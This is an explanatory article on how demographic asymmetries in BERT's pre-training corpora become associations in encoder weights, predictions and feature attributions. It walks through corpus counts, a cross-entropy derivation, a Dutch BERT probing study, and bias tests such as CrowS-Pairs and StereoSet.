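# How biases in pre-training corpora carry into fine-tuned BERT-style language models and their feature attributions

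## What BERT-style models are, and what it means for one to be biased

Google researchers released BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), a neural network for processing text, in 2018. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns a text into lists of numbers (vectors) that a further layer can use to sort, search for or score the text. An encoder does not write replies as a chatbot does. Developers first train BERT and its many descendants on a pre-training corpus, a large general collection of books, encyclopedia articles or web pages, and then adapt them to a single task with a much smaller set of labelled examples.

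Women and men, or members of different religions, appear in pre-training corpora in unequal numbers and in different roles, and a model can learn this pattern along with grammar. To judge whether it matters, an auditor has to find out how much of the pattern remains after the model is fine-tuned for a task, and whether it appears in the model's decisions or only in the explanations that software generates for them.

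### From a sentence to a prediction

BERT processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), so a common word is usually a single token and a rare one is split into several. The program also places a special classification token in front of every text. This token doesn't represent a word, and its vector serves as a summary of the whole text.

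The embedding layer comes first and is a table with one row per token. The row for "kitchen" holds that token's starting vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original models. The row is the same whether the sentence is about a restaurant or a doll's house. BERT also adds a vector for the token's position and one that marks which sentence it belongs to, since some tasks use pairs of sentences. The table's 30,000 rows account for about 23 million of the smaller model's 110 million weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

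The model uses context through its attention layers, of which the smaller version has 12 and the larger has 24. Each layer adds to every token's vector a weighted mix of the vectors of the other tokens, both to its left and to its right. After the first layer, the vectors at "kitchen" and "she" already contain some information from each other. This mixing makes the model good at language, but it also makes it hard to tell which word was responsible for an output.

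The classification layer, at the top of the model, multiplies the final vector of the special first token by a table of weights to produce a probability for each label. For a task with two labels, that table has only 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the rest of the model.

### Two stages of training

Pre-training needs no labels, because the words to be predicted are already in the text. Devlin and colleagues selected 15 per cent of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict them from the words around them. They replaced most of the selected tokens with a blank marker, but replaced one in ten with a random token and left one in ten unchanged, so that the model would not depend on a marker that never occurs in later use. They also trained the model to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter,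 Better, Faster, Longer*, left this second task out of a later encoder, ModernBERT, because it took computing time and improved nothing.

In masked-word training, a model might have to predict the hidden first word of "She prepares dinner in the kitchen". "She", "he" and "grandfather" would all be grammatical. If the corpus mentions kitchens near women more often than near men, giving "she" a higher probability reduces the model's error, so training shifts the weights that way. This is correct under the training objective, which does not distinguish rules of English from the habits of the people who wrote the books.

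In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer attaches a new classification layer with random weights, runs labelled examples through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a few thousand examples as the usual requirement. Fine-tuning is quick enough that Devlin and colleagues estimated anyone could reproduce each of their results within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware.

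Researchers differ on which weights to adjust during fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues adjusted all of them. *GECOBench* (2026), a study of explanation methods from two Berlin institutions, describes training only the classification layer and freezing everything beneath it as standard. The choice matters a good deal for bias, because freezing the lower layers leaves every association from pre-training unchanged, and the new layer can only adjust how much each one affects the output. Full fine-tuning can alter the associations themselves, but it isn't guaranteed to.

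### What a feature attribution looks like

A classifier returns a label and a probability but no explanation. A feature attribution is an attempt to explain a prediction afterward by giving each word a score meant to measure how much it contributed. Some methods compute these scores from the model's gradients, while others change the input and measure how the output changes.

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned BERT to label the subject of a sentence as female or male, and runs it on "She prepares dinner in the kitchen". (The sentence comes from *GECOBench*, where it continues "while he is outside fixing the car".) The classifier answers "female", which is correct. The attribution might look like this, with invented scores that add up to 1:

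| She | prepares | dinner | in | the | kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The pronoun gets more than half of the total, as one would hope, and "kitchen" gets more than a quarter. If the program had split a word into pieces, the word's score would be the sum of the pieces' scores.

Whether a score of 0.28 on "kitchen" is a fault depends on the task data. The dataset behind *GECOBench* contains a female, a male and a non-binary version of each sentence, which differ only in the gendered words. "Kitchen" therefore occurs equally often under every label, so the word alone predicts the label no better than chance. In a set of ordinary novels, "kitchen" might predict a female subject, and a high score would then accurately reflect a pattern in the data, even if an unwelcome one.

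Even with balanced data, the score alone doesn't show whether the classifier relies on "kitchen" or the attribution method has wrongly assigned the score to that word.

### Three findings that go by the name of bias

The first is an association in the weights. Before the model is fine-tuned for any task, its vectors place "kitchen" nearer to women than to men. Researchers call this upstream bias and measure it on the pre-trained model. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and found a direction in its vectors that separated female words from male ones. They then checked which side the profession fell on in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The profession matched the gender in the sentence far more often when the pairing was stereotypical. "Plumber" often stayed on the male side despite the explicit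 "she". Dutch may exaggerate the effect, since its unmarked job titles are historically the male forms, but the result shows that an association can persist even when the sentence contradicts it.

Downstream bias is unequal treatment in the fine-tuned classifier's predictions. For example, the classifier might label sentences like "He prepares dinner in the kitchen" as female more often than it labels sentences like "She fixes the car" as male. An auditor can establish this by comparing the outputs with the correct labels, without examining the model's internals.

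An explanation has skewed attributions when it gives weight to words unrelated to the label, or does so more for one group than for another. For example, "kitchen" might score 0.28 when the subject is "she" and 0.05 when it is "he".

It is tempting to treat these as one fault seen from three sides. They can come apart, as some simple constructed cases show.

A BERT model whose weights strongly link kitchens with women can be fine-tuned to tell present-tense sentences from past-tense ones. If the classification layer uses only tense, "She prepares dinner" and "He prepares dinner" get the same label with the same probability, and the attribution goes to "prepares". The link between kitchens and women is still in the weights and could affect predictions on a different task.

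A gender classifier with no such link, which depends only on the pronoun, can still make more errors on sentences about women. If its developer sets it to answer "female" only when the probability of that label exceeds 0.9, it will mislabel a sentence about a woman that scores 0.8 but correctly label a sentence about a man with equally strong evidence. This happens even though the weights encode no stereotype and the attribution falls entirely on "she" and "he", as it should.

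With an even cut-off, the same classifier makes fair predictions, but explanations of those predictions can still be skewed. Some attribution methods repeatedly delete random words and fit a simple formula to the results. With too few repetitions, "kitchen" may be deleted mostly in the same rounds as "she", and the formula then assigns it part of the pronoun's score. The male version of the sentence has its own random deletions, so it may not show the same error.

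That last outcome can also have causes other than chance. *GECOBench* cites earlier work in which attribution methods regularly gave importance to suppressor variables. These are inputs with no statistical relation to the label that a model still uses to raise its accuracy, for instance by cancelling noise in another input.

Evidence from real models is less clear-cut than the constructed cases. *GECOBench* compared several versions of BERT that classified gender with an accuracy near or above 80 per cent, and found that their attributions differed depending on which layers the training had updated. So attributions can change while accuracy hardly does. But two classifiers with the same overall accuracy can spread their errors differently between women and men, so this comparison alone does not show that attributions can change without a change in how equally a model treats them.

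### Where encoders run today

Auditing BERT, a 2018 design, is still of practical interest because the model is still downloaded heavily. The *BERT community* page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lists 41.8 million downloads for the original English BERT. Another Hugging Face listing gives 66.9 million. Neither listing is dated, but the site's counts normally cover about a month. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) found that text encoders made up more than 45 per cent of downloads from those 50 publishers, while decoders, the text-generating models behind chatbots, made up 9.5 per cent. Newer releases have not displaced the old ones. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded in the first seven months of the year. Downloads are a rough guide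 to use because they measure file retrievals, as Friedman notes in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. An automated system can fetch the same model every time it restarts.

Encoders remain in use mainly because they are small enough to process large collections of documents at low cost. Warner and colleagues describe how classification and retrieval still run on them for this reason. Retrieval includes finding the documents that a chatbot then draws on for its answer. *NeoMME* (2026) cites Ettin, a matched comparison of encoders and decoders, in which encoders did better on classification and retrieval and decoders did better on generation. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) adds that encoders also filter the text on which developers train much larger models, so a bias in an encoder could affect what a chatbot learns.

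Newer BERT-style models include ModernBERT, *NeoBERT* (2025) and the multilingual *EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025), all released within a few months of one another. UltraBERT followed in the autumn of 2026 and was the first encoder to lead on both classification and retrieval. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) then introduced two very small models.

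| Model | Released | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 110 and 340 million | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
| ModernBERT | December 2024 | 149 and 395 million | 2 trillion tokens, mostly English |
| NeoBERT | February 2025 | 250 million | 2.8 terabytes of web text |
| EuroBERT | March 2025 | 210 million to 2.1 billion | 5 trillion tokens in 15 languages |
| UltraBERT | October 2026 | 150 and 380 million | 2 trillion tokens |
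| ModernELECTRA | November 2026 | 31 and 61 million | about 1 trillion tokens for each model |

ModernBERT, EuroBERT and UltraBERT all still train by predicting hidden words, so they can still learn to favour "she" when "kitchen" appears nearby. ModernELECTRA mainly learns to detect words that a helper model has replaced. But the helper was trained to predict hidden words, and Shtopko and colleagues initialised ModernELECTRA with a copy of the helper's embedding table.

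Auditors can inspect the original BERT's training data more easily than ModernBERT's. The original learned partly from Wikipedia, where anyone can count how often each pronoun appears near a word like "kitchen". *NeoBERT* lists ModernBERT's data sources as undisclosed, and Warner and colleagues describe them only in general terms, as web documents, code and scientific literature. Evidence on attributions for newer models is also lacking. *GECOBench* covers only gender, in English, in the original BERT, and its results may or may not hold for models trained on hundreds of times more text.

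### Two uses where it matters

A recruitment site might use an encoder to sort short biographies by occupation so that a hospital can find surgeons. The pronoun in a biography should not affect the result. But if the model's weights link "she" to nursing, a female surgeon can end up in the wrong list, and neither she nor the hospital is likely to find out. A skewed attribution makes the error harder to catch, because it may highlight words that look like good reasons, such as "patients" and "ward", when the pronoun actually changed the result.

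Comment moderation raises the same problem with identity terms, words that name a demographic group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". If these words appear mostly in hostile passages of the corpus, a filter for abusive language may learn to treat them as signs of abuse and remove a comment in which a man mentions that he is gay. A moderator reviewing the removal may have little to go on besides the words an attribution method highlights. *GECOBench* warns that attribution methods may highlight gender-related words because of bias rather than meaning, which leaves developers unable to tell a flaw in the model from an artefact of the data. The study tested gender classification and did not test a comment filter, so applying its warning here is an extrapolation.

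## How demographic asymmetries in a corpus become associations in the weights

*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) reports that BERT was trained on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same basic design, was also trained on BookCorpus, along with news and web pages. Warner and colleagues name only broad kinds of sources for ModernBERT, so most of the documented asymmetries come from the older corpora.

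### Books, articles and filters

Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT built BookCorpus by downloading free books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books. They released a short description of the collection and six summary statistics. Bandy and Vincent later obtained the files and wrote a datasheet for them in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021). A datasheet is a standard set of answers about what a dataset contains and how it was made. They could not confirm that Google used exactly these files, although the word and sentence counts match the original description.

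Bandy and Vincent found that only 7,185 of the 11,038 books in BookCorpus were distinct. They counted 2,930 titles that appeared more than once, including six that appeared five times each. The model trains on every copy, so a stereotype in one of those six books has about five times the influence it would have if the book appeared once.

Romance accounted for 26.1 per cent of the files in BookCorpus, against 16.0 per cent of everything Smashwords listed in 2021. Bandy and Vincent cite one novel in the collection tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on the site, and they argue that such books could contribute to gender discrimination in language software. One example doesn't establish how common these books are in the collection. Prolific authors probably also account for much of the text. Among the free books on Smashwords, a tenth of the authors wrote 59 per cent of the words. If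 BookCorpus is similarly concentrated, about 350 people wrote most of it.

The evidence on religion is weaker because the original BookCorpus has no subject labels. Bandy and Vincent instead tallied subjects in a 2020 replica and found 229 books about Islam and 154 about Christianity. Smashwords as a whole had more books about Christianity (2,671) than about Islam (1,305). Selecting only free, long books may therefore change which religion appears more often in a model's training data, even though the rule has nothing to do with religion. The tallies cover only the subject of each book, so they don't show what its author believes.

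Filtering web text before training can change the demographic balance again. C4, a filtered web crawl that Google built for a different model, leaves out every document that contains any word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the list was previously used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggested queries. It includes slurs, but also "sex", which appears in medical advice and articles about same-sex marriage as well as in pornography. The study therefore examined whether the filter disproportionately removed documents that mention minority identities or use non-white dialects of English. A filter meant to protect a group may also remove what its members write about themselves, so that other people's writing makes up a larger share of the remaining text about them.

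### Unequal numbers, unequal roles and unstated norms

Tan and Celis counted the sentences in each of BERT's two corpora that contain a form of "he" or "she". Wikipedia had 16.3 million with a male pronoun and 4.8 million with a female one, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. BookCorpus had 18.7 million and 13.5 million, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Across both corpora, male pronouns appear in nearly twice as many sentences as female ones.

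A corpus can also have more influence than its size suggests. In these counts, BookCorpus supplies only a quarter of BERT's words but almost three quarters of the sentences with a female pronoun. Much of what BERT could learn about how English uses "she" therefore came from self-published fiction, much of it romance.

Other counts also skew male. *Mind the GAP* reported in 2018, the year BERT was released, that under 15 per cent of Wikipedia biographies were about women. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) found about 1.5 times as many distinct male entities as female ones in a random sample of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. *MISGENDERED* (2023) found that more documents contained masculine pronouns than feminine ones in each of three large collections, C4, OpenWebText and the Pile.

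Including equal numbers of men and women in a corpus would not remove differences in how it describes them. *Mind the GAP* cites earlier research in which women's biographies on Wikipedia were more likely to mention marriage or divorce, and men's biographies used abstract terms that were more positive. If editors added biographies of women until the two groups were equal in number, "she" would still occur near "divorced" more often than "he".

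Reporting bias is harder to see in a count because it concerns what writers leave out, and they tend to leave out what they take to be obvious. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) gives the standard example of bananas, which people usually picture as yellow even though "green banana" tends to be more frequent in text than "yellow banana". It also gives an example from a set of photo captions, which describe one child as "a little girl" and another as "an Asian girl". The first child is white, which the caption writer evidently saw no need to mention.

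*Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) found little support for the idea that writers mention gender only when it is surprising, which would put "female" mostly before jobs that men dominate and "male" mostly before jobs that women dominate. The study tested this with 37 job titles, using Wikipedia, a Reddit collection of 119 billion words and US labour statistics. The correlation between how lopsided a job's gender split is and how often writers mention gender was close to zero, at 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. On Reddit, mentions of either gender instead increased with the share of women in the job, with a correlation of about 0.5. On Wikipedia that correlation was 0.2 at most.

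Single jobs can look like confirmation. Reddit users write "male nurse" twice as often as "female nurse". But about 82 per cent of US librarians are women, and Wikipedia contains "female librarian" 106 times and "male librarian" only 18 times. What gets a mention there seems to be womanhood more than rarity. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) gives totals that fit this reading: "female" occurs 282,159 times in the April 2021 Wikipedia and "male" 181,471 times, although male pronouns are far more common there. (Some of these uses will describe animals and plants.)

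The pattern for race is similar. In a 20-billion-word collection of online news, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez found that "black" precedes "woman" about three times as often as "white" does, although white Americans far outnumber black Americans. News writers also mentioned race more often for women than for men, except with the term "white". The researchers then inserted racial terms into thousands of ordinary sentences about "a woman", "a man" or "a person" and measured how this changed each sentence's predictability for BERT and two of its descendants, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Every term made the sentences less predictable, but the effect was smaller for "a woman" than for "a man" in all three models. These models were not trained on the news collection, so the study shows a similarity between human writing and model weights but does not trace one to the other.

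### Why training reproduces corpus frequencies

Suppose the sentence "___ is a plumber" occurs 100 times in a corpus, 90 times with "he" in the blank and 10 times with "she". BERT's training procedure hides words at random, whatever they are, so the hidden words keep the same proportions on average. For each hidden word, the procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. If the model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" the remaining 1 − q, the average penalty for this sentence is

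−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "he" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.398 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 |

The penalty is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9, which matches its frequency in the corpus. An even split between "he" and "she" more than doubles the penalty. Overconfidence in "he" also raises it, because the ten sentences with "she" then incur very large penalties.

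Each sentence with "he" in the blank raises the model's internal score for "he" by an amount proportional to 1 − q, and each sentence with "she" lowers it by an amount proportional to q. When q is 0.5, the 90 "he" sentences raise the score by 45 units and the 10 "she" sentences lower it by 5, so the score rises overall. When q reaches 0.9, the increase and decrease are both 9 units, so the score stops changing.

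The result also holds for more than two candidates. Let p be a word's share of the blanks in the corpus and q the probability the model gives it. The penalty exceeds its minimum by the sum of p ln(p/q) over all words. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, setting x = q/p shows that this sum cannot be negative. It is zero only when q equals p for every word. Words such as "John" and "it" can therefore fill the same blank without changing the ratio of "he" to "she" that minimizes the penalty.

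Cross-entropy thus rewards a model for matching the proportions in the corpus, not for exaggerating them. Exaggeration can come later, from how people use the model's probabilities. If "he" is the most likely word for a blank, a program that always picks the most likely word will write "he" 100 times out of 100.

Part of the 90 to 10 split comes from how common each pronoun is in the corpus overall. If "he" is three times as common as "she", the expected odds in a neutral sentence are 3 to 1. The odds in the plumber sentence are 9 to 1, which is three times as high, and that factor of three is the association between plumbers and men beyond the base rate. A job that occurs with "he" 75 times and "she" 25 times has a factor of one, so it has no association of its own, even though the model will predict "he" three times in four.

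The same division works on real counts. Tan and Celis report how often sentences with each pronoun also mention a stereotypically male or female job, as classified by a list drawn from US labour data. Multiplying their percentages by their totals gives the following ratios of "he" sentences to "she" sentences.

| Corpus | All sentences with the pronoun | With a stereotypically male job | With a stereotypically female job |
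|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

For stereotypically male jobs, the pronoun ratio is about 1.6 times the base rate in the books and 1.7 times in Wikipedia. For stereotypically female jobs, it is close to the base rate, at about 0.9 and 1.0 times. Even near those jobs, "he" is the more frequent pronoun in both corpora. In Wikipedia, this is more likely because the text is mostly about men than because it specifically associates jobs such as nursing with men. The counts are rough, since a pronoun in the same sentence as a job title may refer to someone else, such as a plumber's customer.

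Dividing by the base rate does not determine what figure would be fair. Women hold 3.5 per cent of US carpentry jobs in the labour statistics that Ju and colleagues used. A corpus that matched the workforce would have "he" about 28 times for every "she" in sentences about individual carpenters, far more lopsided than the plumber example. An auditor who reports an association has to say whether it is being compared with the corpus average, the workforce or equal treatment, because the same model can look biased by one standard and not by another.

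Reporting bias complicates this further, because the best prediction depends on the wording rather than on the job itself. Ju and colleagues found "female lawyer" 1,507 times in Wikipedia and "male lawyer" 252 times. For a blank directly before "lawyer", the penalty is lowest when the model gives "female" about six times the probability of "male". In the same corpus, a blank at the start of "___ is a lawyer" could easily favour "he". The model can learn both patterns, so someone who tests only one will miss the other.

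### How an association reaches sentences the corpus does not contain

The sentence discussed so far recurs word for word in the corpus. Most sentences a fine-tuned classifier receives never occurred there, so a table of counts would have no entries for them. BERT uses the same weights to make predictions for every sentence, so an association learned from one sentence can appear in its predictions for another.

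The last step in predicting a hidden word makes this visible. BERT's layers turn the sentence around the blank into a vector, h. Each candidate word has a vector of its own, v, and a constant, b. The word's score is the product of h and v, plus b. The logarithm of the odds of "he" against "she" is then

h · (v_he − v_she) + (b_he − b_she)

The constants stay the same in every sentence, so they can hold the base rate. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 1.1. The plumber sentence needs odds of 9 to 1, or about 2.2, so the other 1.1 has to come from h. In other words, the vector that BERT computes from "is a plumber" has to lean in the direction that separates "he" from "she". (Nothing forces training to divide the total this neatly, but the two parts have to add up to it.)

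To produce that lean, training changes the row for "plumber" in the embedding layer and the attention weights that carry information from "plumber" to the blank. The model also uses that row when it chooses between "his" and "her" in "The plumber washed ___ hands", and it uses the attention weights in every sentence.

Words that the corpus never pairs with a pronoun can pick up the gender association too. "Pipefitter" is rare, but it occurs near "valve", "leak" and "boiler" much as "plumber" does, and training to predict those neighbours tends to give the two words similar vectors. Suppose "pipefitter" shifts the log-odds toward "he" by 80 per cent as much as "plumber" does. The log-odds are then 1.1 plus 0.88, which makes "he" about seven times as likely as "she" in "___ is a pipefitter".

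Generalising like this is the main reason for pre-training a model, but it can also give a word associations that don't match how the corpus uses it. If the corpus contains a handful of pipefitters and all of them are women, the shared weights may still place the word near "plumber" and "electrician", because those words appear far more often and fitting them lowers the average penalty more. The 0.9 in the plumber example is therefore a target for one sentence taken alone. Training fits the same weights to millions of such targets, and the model's predictions may not reach many of them.

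First names seem to behave similarly. In *MISGENDERED*, the language models predicted feminine pronouns correctly 2.1 times as often for people with female names as for people with male names. The study suggests that the models memorised which pronouns go with which names in their training text.

### A Dutch BERT followed through training

The derivation explains why associations should form but not when, or how strongly they compete with other information in a sentence. The study by Klein and colleagues, published in May 2026, addresses both points for a single model. They trained the model from scratch on books from SoNaR-500, a reference collection of written Dutch, and saved copies of it during training. They used 80 per cent of the 508 books, which had about 26 million words in total, for training and kept the rest for validation and testing. They did not correct the uneven presence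 of women and men in the books. Because the model started from scratch, any association in its weights had to come from these books and not from an earlier, mostly English corpus.

At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), they collected final-layer vectors for up to 200 occurrences each of clearly gendered words such as "moeder" (mother) and "oom" (uncle). They left out "zij", which can mean "she" or "they", and "haar", which can mean "her" or "hair". They then fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the flat boundary that best separates the male and female words' vectors. They took the direction perpendicular to this boundary as the model's gender direction at that checkpoint. They used all occurrences of a given word either for fitting or for testing, so the classifier could not score well by memorising that "moeder" is female.

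The classifier's accuracy began at chance (0.50), reached 0.68 by the end of the second pass through the books, and stayed just above 0.92 from about the twentieth. The model's error on hidden words in the validation books fell sharply between passes 16 and 20, so gender became easy to separate at about the time the model got much better at Dutch in general. An earlier study of an English long short-term memory network, an older design, found the peak after only three passes.

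The information about gender was spread across more than one of the vectors' 768 dimensions. The best single dimension classified gender with an accuracy of about 77 per cent, but removing it left the full classifier above 92 per cent. Switching off one dimension would therefore not delete gender from such a model.

Klein and colleagues also fitted classifiers to one dimension at a time and found that many of them recognised male words well, while few recognised female words. They read this as a sign that the model encodes male as a diffuse default and female as a special case. A simpler explanation could be that the classifiers were weak and labelled almost every word male, which would produce the same pattern whatever the vectors contain. The result is therefore consistent with their account but gives it little support.

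The main experiment used 5,148 short sentences of the form "De vrouw is een directeur" ("The woman is a director"). The researchers labelled a job as stereotypically female if women held more than half of the positions in Dutch employment statistics for 2024, and as stereotypically male otherwise. For each sentence, they checked whether the final-layer vector of the job title fell on the male or the female side of the gender direction, and counted the result as correct if it matched the gender of the person in the sentence. Accuracy was 82.5 per cent for stereotypical pairings and 43.7 per cent for anti-stereotypical ones.

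Many Dutch job titles have both an unmarked form, historically male but now often used for everyone, and a form with a female ending, such as "directrice". For women in stereotypically male jobs, accuracy was 83 per cent with the female ending and 9 per cent without it.

Reporting the results as the share of job titles placed on the male side, correctly or not, shows the role of the sentence more clearly.

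| Job title | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male job, unmarked | 93% | 91% |
| Stereotypically female job, unmarked | 40% | 40% |
| Stereotypically male job, female ending | not tested | 17% |
| Stereotypically female job, female ending | not tested | 3% |

With an unmarked title, changing the subject from a man to a woman moved the result by two percentage points in one row and by none in the other, so the result depended almost entirely on the job title. The drop from 82.5 to 43.7 per cent follows almost directly, because a result that does not depend on the subject will be right only when the subject fits the stereotype.

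The study's most serious limitation, which Klein and colleagues acknowledge, is that their gender direction mixes grammatical gender (word endings) with social gender (who does the job). The 9 per cent in the same table could mean that the model links directors with men, or only that it treats any noun without a female ending as male, as was long the convention in Dutch. Grammar alone cannot easily explain the first two rows, since both contain unmarked nouns and differ by more than 50 points. But it could still contribute, because "receptionist" is spelled like the start of the female form "receptioniste". The two may therefore share tokens, and the unmarked title could pick up a female lean from its marked counterpart.

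Researchers working on Spanish and French can separate grammatical gender from social gender by using nouns for objects, which have only grammatical gender. Dutch no longer marks objects as masculine or feminine in a way that would allow this. Klein and colleagues instead propose invented job titles, such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", which differ in their endings but carry no stereotype.

The direction itself is a second source of uncertainty, because the researchers derived it from words like "mother" and "uncle", and the vector for "directeur" may encode the subject's gender along another direction that the test does not measure. The low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to retain the information that the subject was a woman. The formula for scoring job titles also omits the constant that set the classifier's boundary, and if that constant was far from zero, some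 titles near the middle fell on the wrong side of the boundary. Klein and colleagues examined only the last layer, so finding where the network encodes the information would require probing each layer.

The training corpus is also small, less than a hundredth the size of the original BERT's. A model trained on more examples of women in unusual jobs might follow the subject more closely. The statistical tests treat the 5,148 sentences as independent, but the sentences reuse a few dozen job titles and subjects many times, so the differences look more certain than they are. The 74-point gap between marked and unmarked nouns would probably still be significant under a stricter test, but the 6-point gap between women and men in anti-stereotypical sentences might not be.

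Klein and colleagues sorted the jobs by who holds them in the Netherlands and did not count how often the 508 books give each job to men and to women. This is the most important omission for tracing the path from corpus to weights. If the novels contain many female directors, the model's association of "directeur" with men would need a different explanation from the one the plumber example suggests. Because SoNaR-500 is fully accessible, other researchers could count how often each title appears with male and female subjects and check whether the jobs with the most lopsided counts also lie furthest along the gender direction.

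## Measuring the associations in a pre-trained model

An auditor who downloads a finished encoder rarely has a known corpus and checkpoints from throughout training, as Klein and colleagues did, but can still make useful measurements with the weights alone. The auditor can have the model fill in a blank, compare the probabilities it gives to two nearly identical sentences, or train a small classifier to recover gender from its vectors.

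### Ranking pronouns in a blank

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* that BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615 in "___ is a doctor". That figure alone is weak evidence that BERT associates doctors with men, because BERT may favour "he" in any sentence with this structure.

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, corrected for this general preference by hiding the job as well. The probability of "he" in "___ is a ___" serves as its prior, which is how likely the model finds the pronoun before it has any information about the job. Let p be a pronoun's probability when the job is visible and π its prior. The score is then

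ln(p_she / π_she) − ln(p_he / π_he)

A negative score means the job shifts the model toward "he", and a positive score means it shifts the model toward "she". A score of zero means the job doesn't change the odds.

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" 0.1 in "___ is a plumber", and the priors are 0.75 and 0.25. The part for "she" is ln(0.1/0.25), or −0.92, and the part for "he" is ln(0.9/0.75), or 0.18. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of about −1.10. Since ln 3 is 1.10, the word "plumber" has tripled the odds of "he", as it did in the plumber counts. Published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same logarithm base, because in base 2 this score would be −1.58.

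Kurita and colleagues compared their score with the Word Embedding Association Test, an older method that measures how close words' vectors are. It can check, for example, whether male names are closer to career words than to family words, and whether female names show the opposite. They ran both methods on BERT for five associations, three of them about gender. None of the associations was statistically significant on the older test, but all five were on theirs. This suggests that their score is more sensitive, but the comparison was not exact. Names made many of the test sentences ungrammatical, so for their own score the researchers replaced them with words such as "he", "she" and "men".

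They also scored lists of words that might appear in job applications. BERT linked 88.5 per cent of the job titles from a list of highly paid county employees and 84.0 per cent of the technology skills more strongly with "he" than with "she". It did the same with 80.0 per cent of positive character traits and 78.9 per cent of negative ones. The similar rates for positive and negative traits are more likely to come from an incomplete correction than from a separate stereotype for each adjective. BERT may favour "he" less in a sentence with two blanks than in almost any sentence with one, in which case almost any word would appear to push it toward "he". An auditor could test this by scoring a few hundred neutral words and checking whether their average is zero.

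### Comparing paired sentences

Pronoun ranking needs a sentence with a slot for a pronoun, which makes it awkward for testing stereotypes about religion, age or disability. CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 English sentence pairs, covers nine categories of stereotype, including these three. To build it, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers in the United States to write a sentence about a disadvantaged group and then change only the words that identify the group. They illustrate the method with the pair "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend".

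To score a sentence, the researchers hide one shared word at a time ("ran", then "into", and so on), record the log probability the model gives the correct word, and add up the results. They never hide "John", "Shaniqua", "his" or "her". John is probably a far more common name in the corpus, so a model that had to predict the names would score the sentence about John higher for that reason alone. With the names visible, the score measures how well the rest of the sentence fits each person.

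The test result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher score. A model that ignores the group should score the more stereotyped sentence higher about half the time, so 50 means no overall preference. BERT-base (the smaller BERT) scored 60.5, RoBERTa-large 64.1 and the largest version of ALBERT 67.0.

A model can also score 50 by strongly favouring the stereotype in half the pairs and the opposite in the other half, whereas a model with only a tiny preference for the stereotype in every pair scores 100. Nangia and colleagues therefore also examined the difference between the two scores in each pair, and noted that these differences would cluster tightly around zero for an unbiased model. An untrained model would also score about 50, because it has learned nothing about English or either group.

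StereoSet, another English test from the same year, includes a check for that last problem. Each of its 16,995 items offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, calculate a stereotype score, which is the percentage of items where the model prefers the stereotyped option to the anti-stereotyped one. They also calculate a language modelling score, the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. They combine the two as

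language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

An ideal model gets a combined score of 100, and one that chooses at random gets 50. BERT-base had a language modelling score of 85.4 and a stereotype score of 58.3, which combine to 71.2. RoBERTa-base had a stereotype score of 50.5, close to the ideal of 50, but it scored the unrelated option higher in nearly a third of comparisons, which lowered its combined score to 67.5. Since RoBERTa usually beats BERT on other language tasks, the scoring procedure may have put it at a disadvantage.

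CrowS-Pairs changes the group in a sentence and keeps the description, whereas StereoSet does the reverse. A model might therefore prefer "soft" to "determined" in the StereoSet example because of how often each word occurs, regardless of what it has learned about girls. An auditor can check for this by replacing "girls" with "boys" and seeing whether the preference changes.

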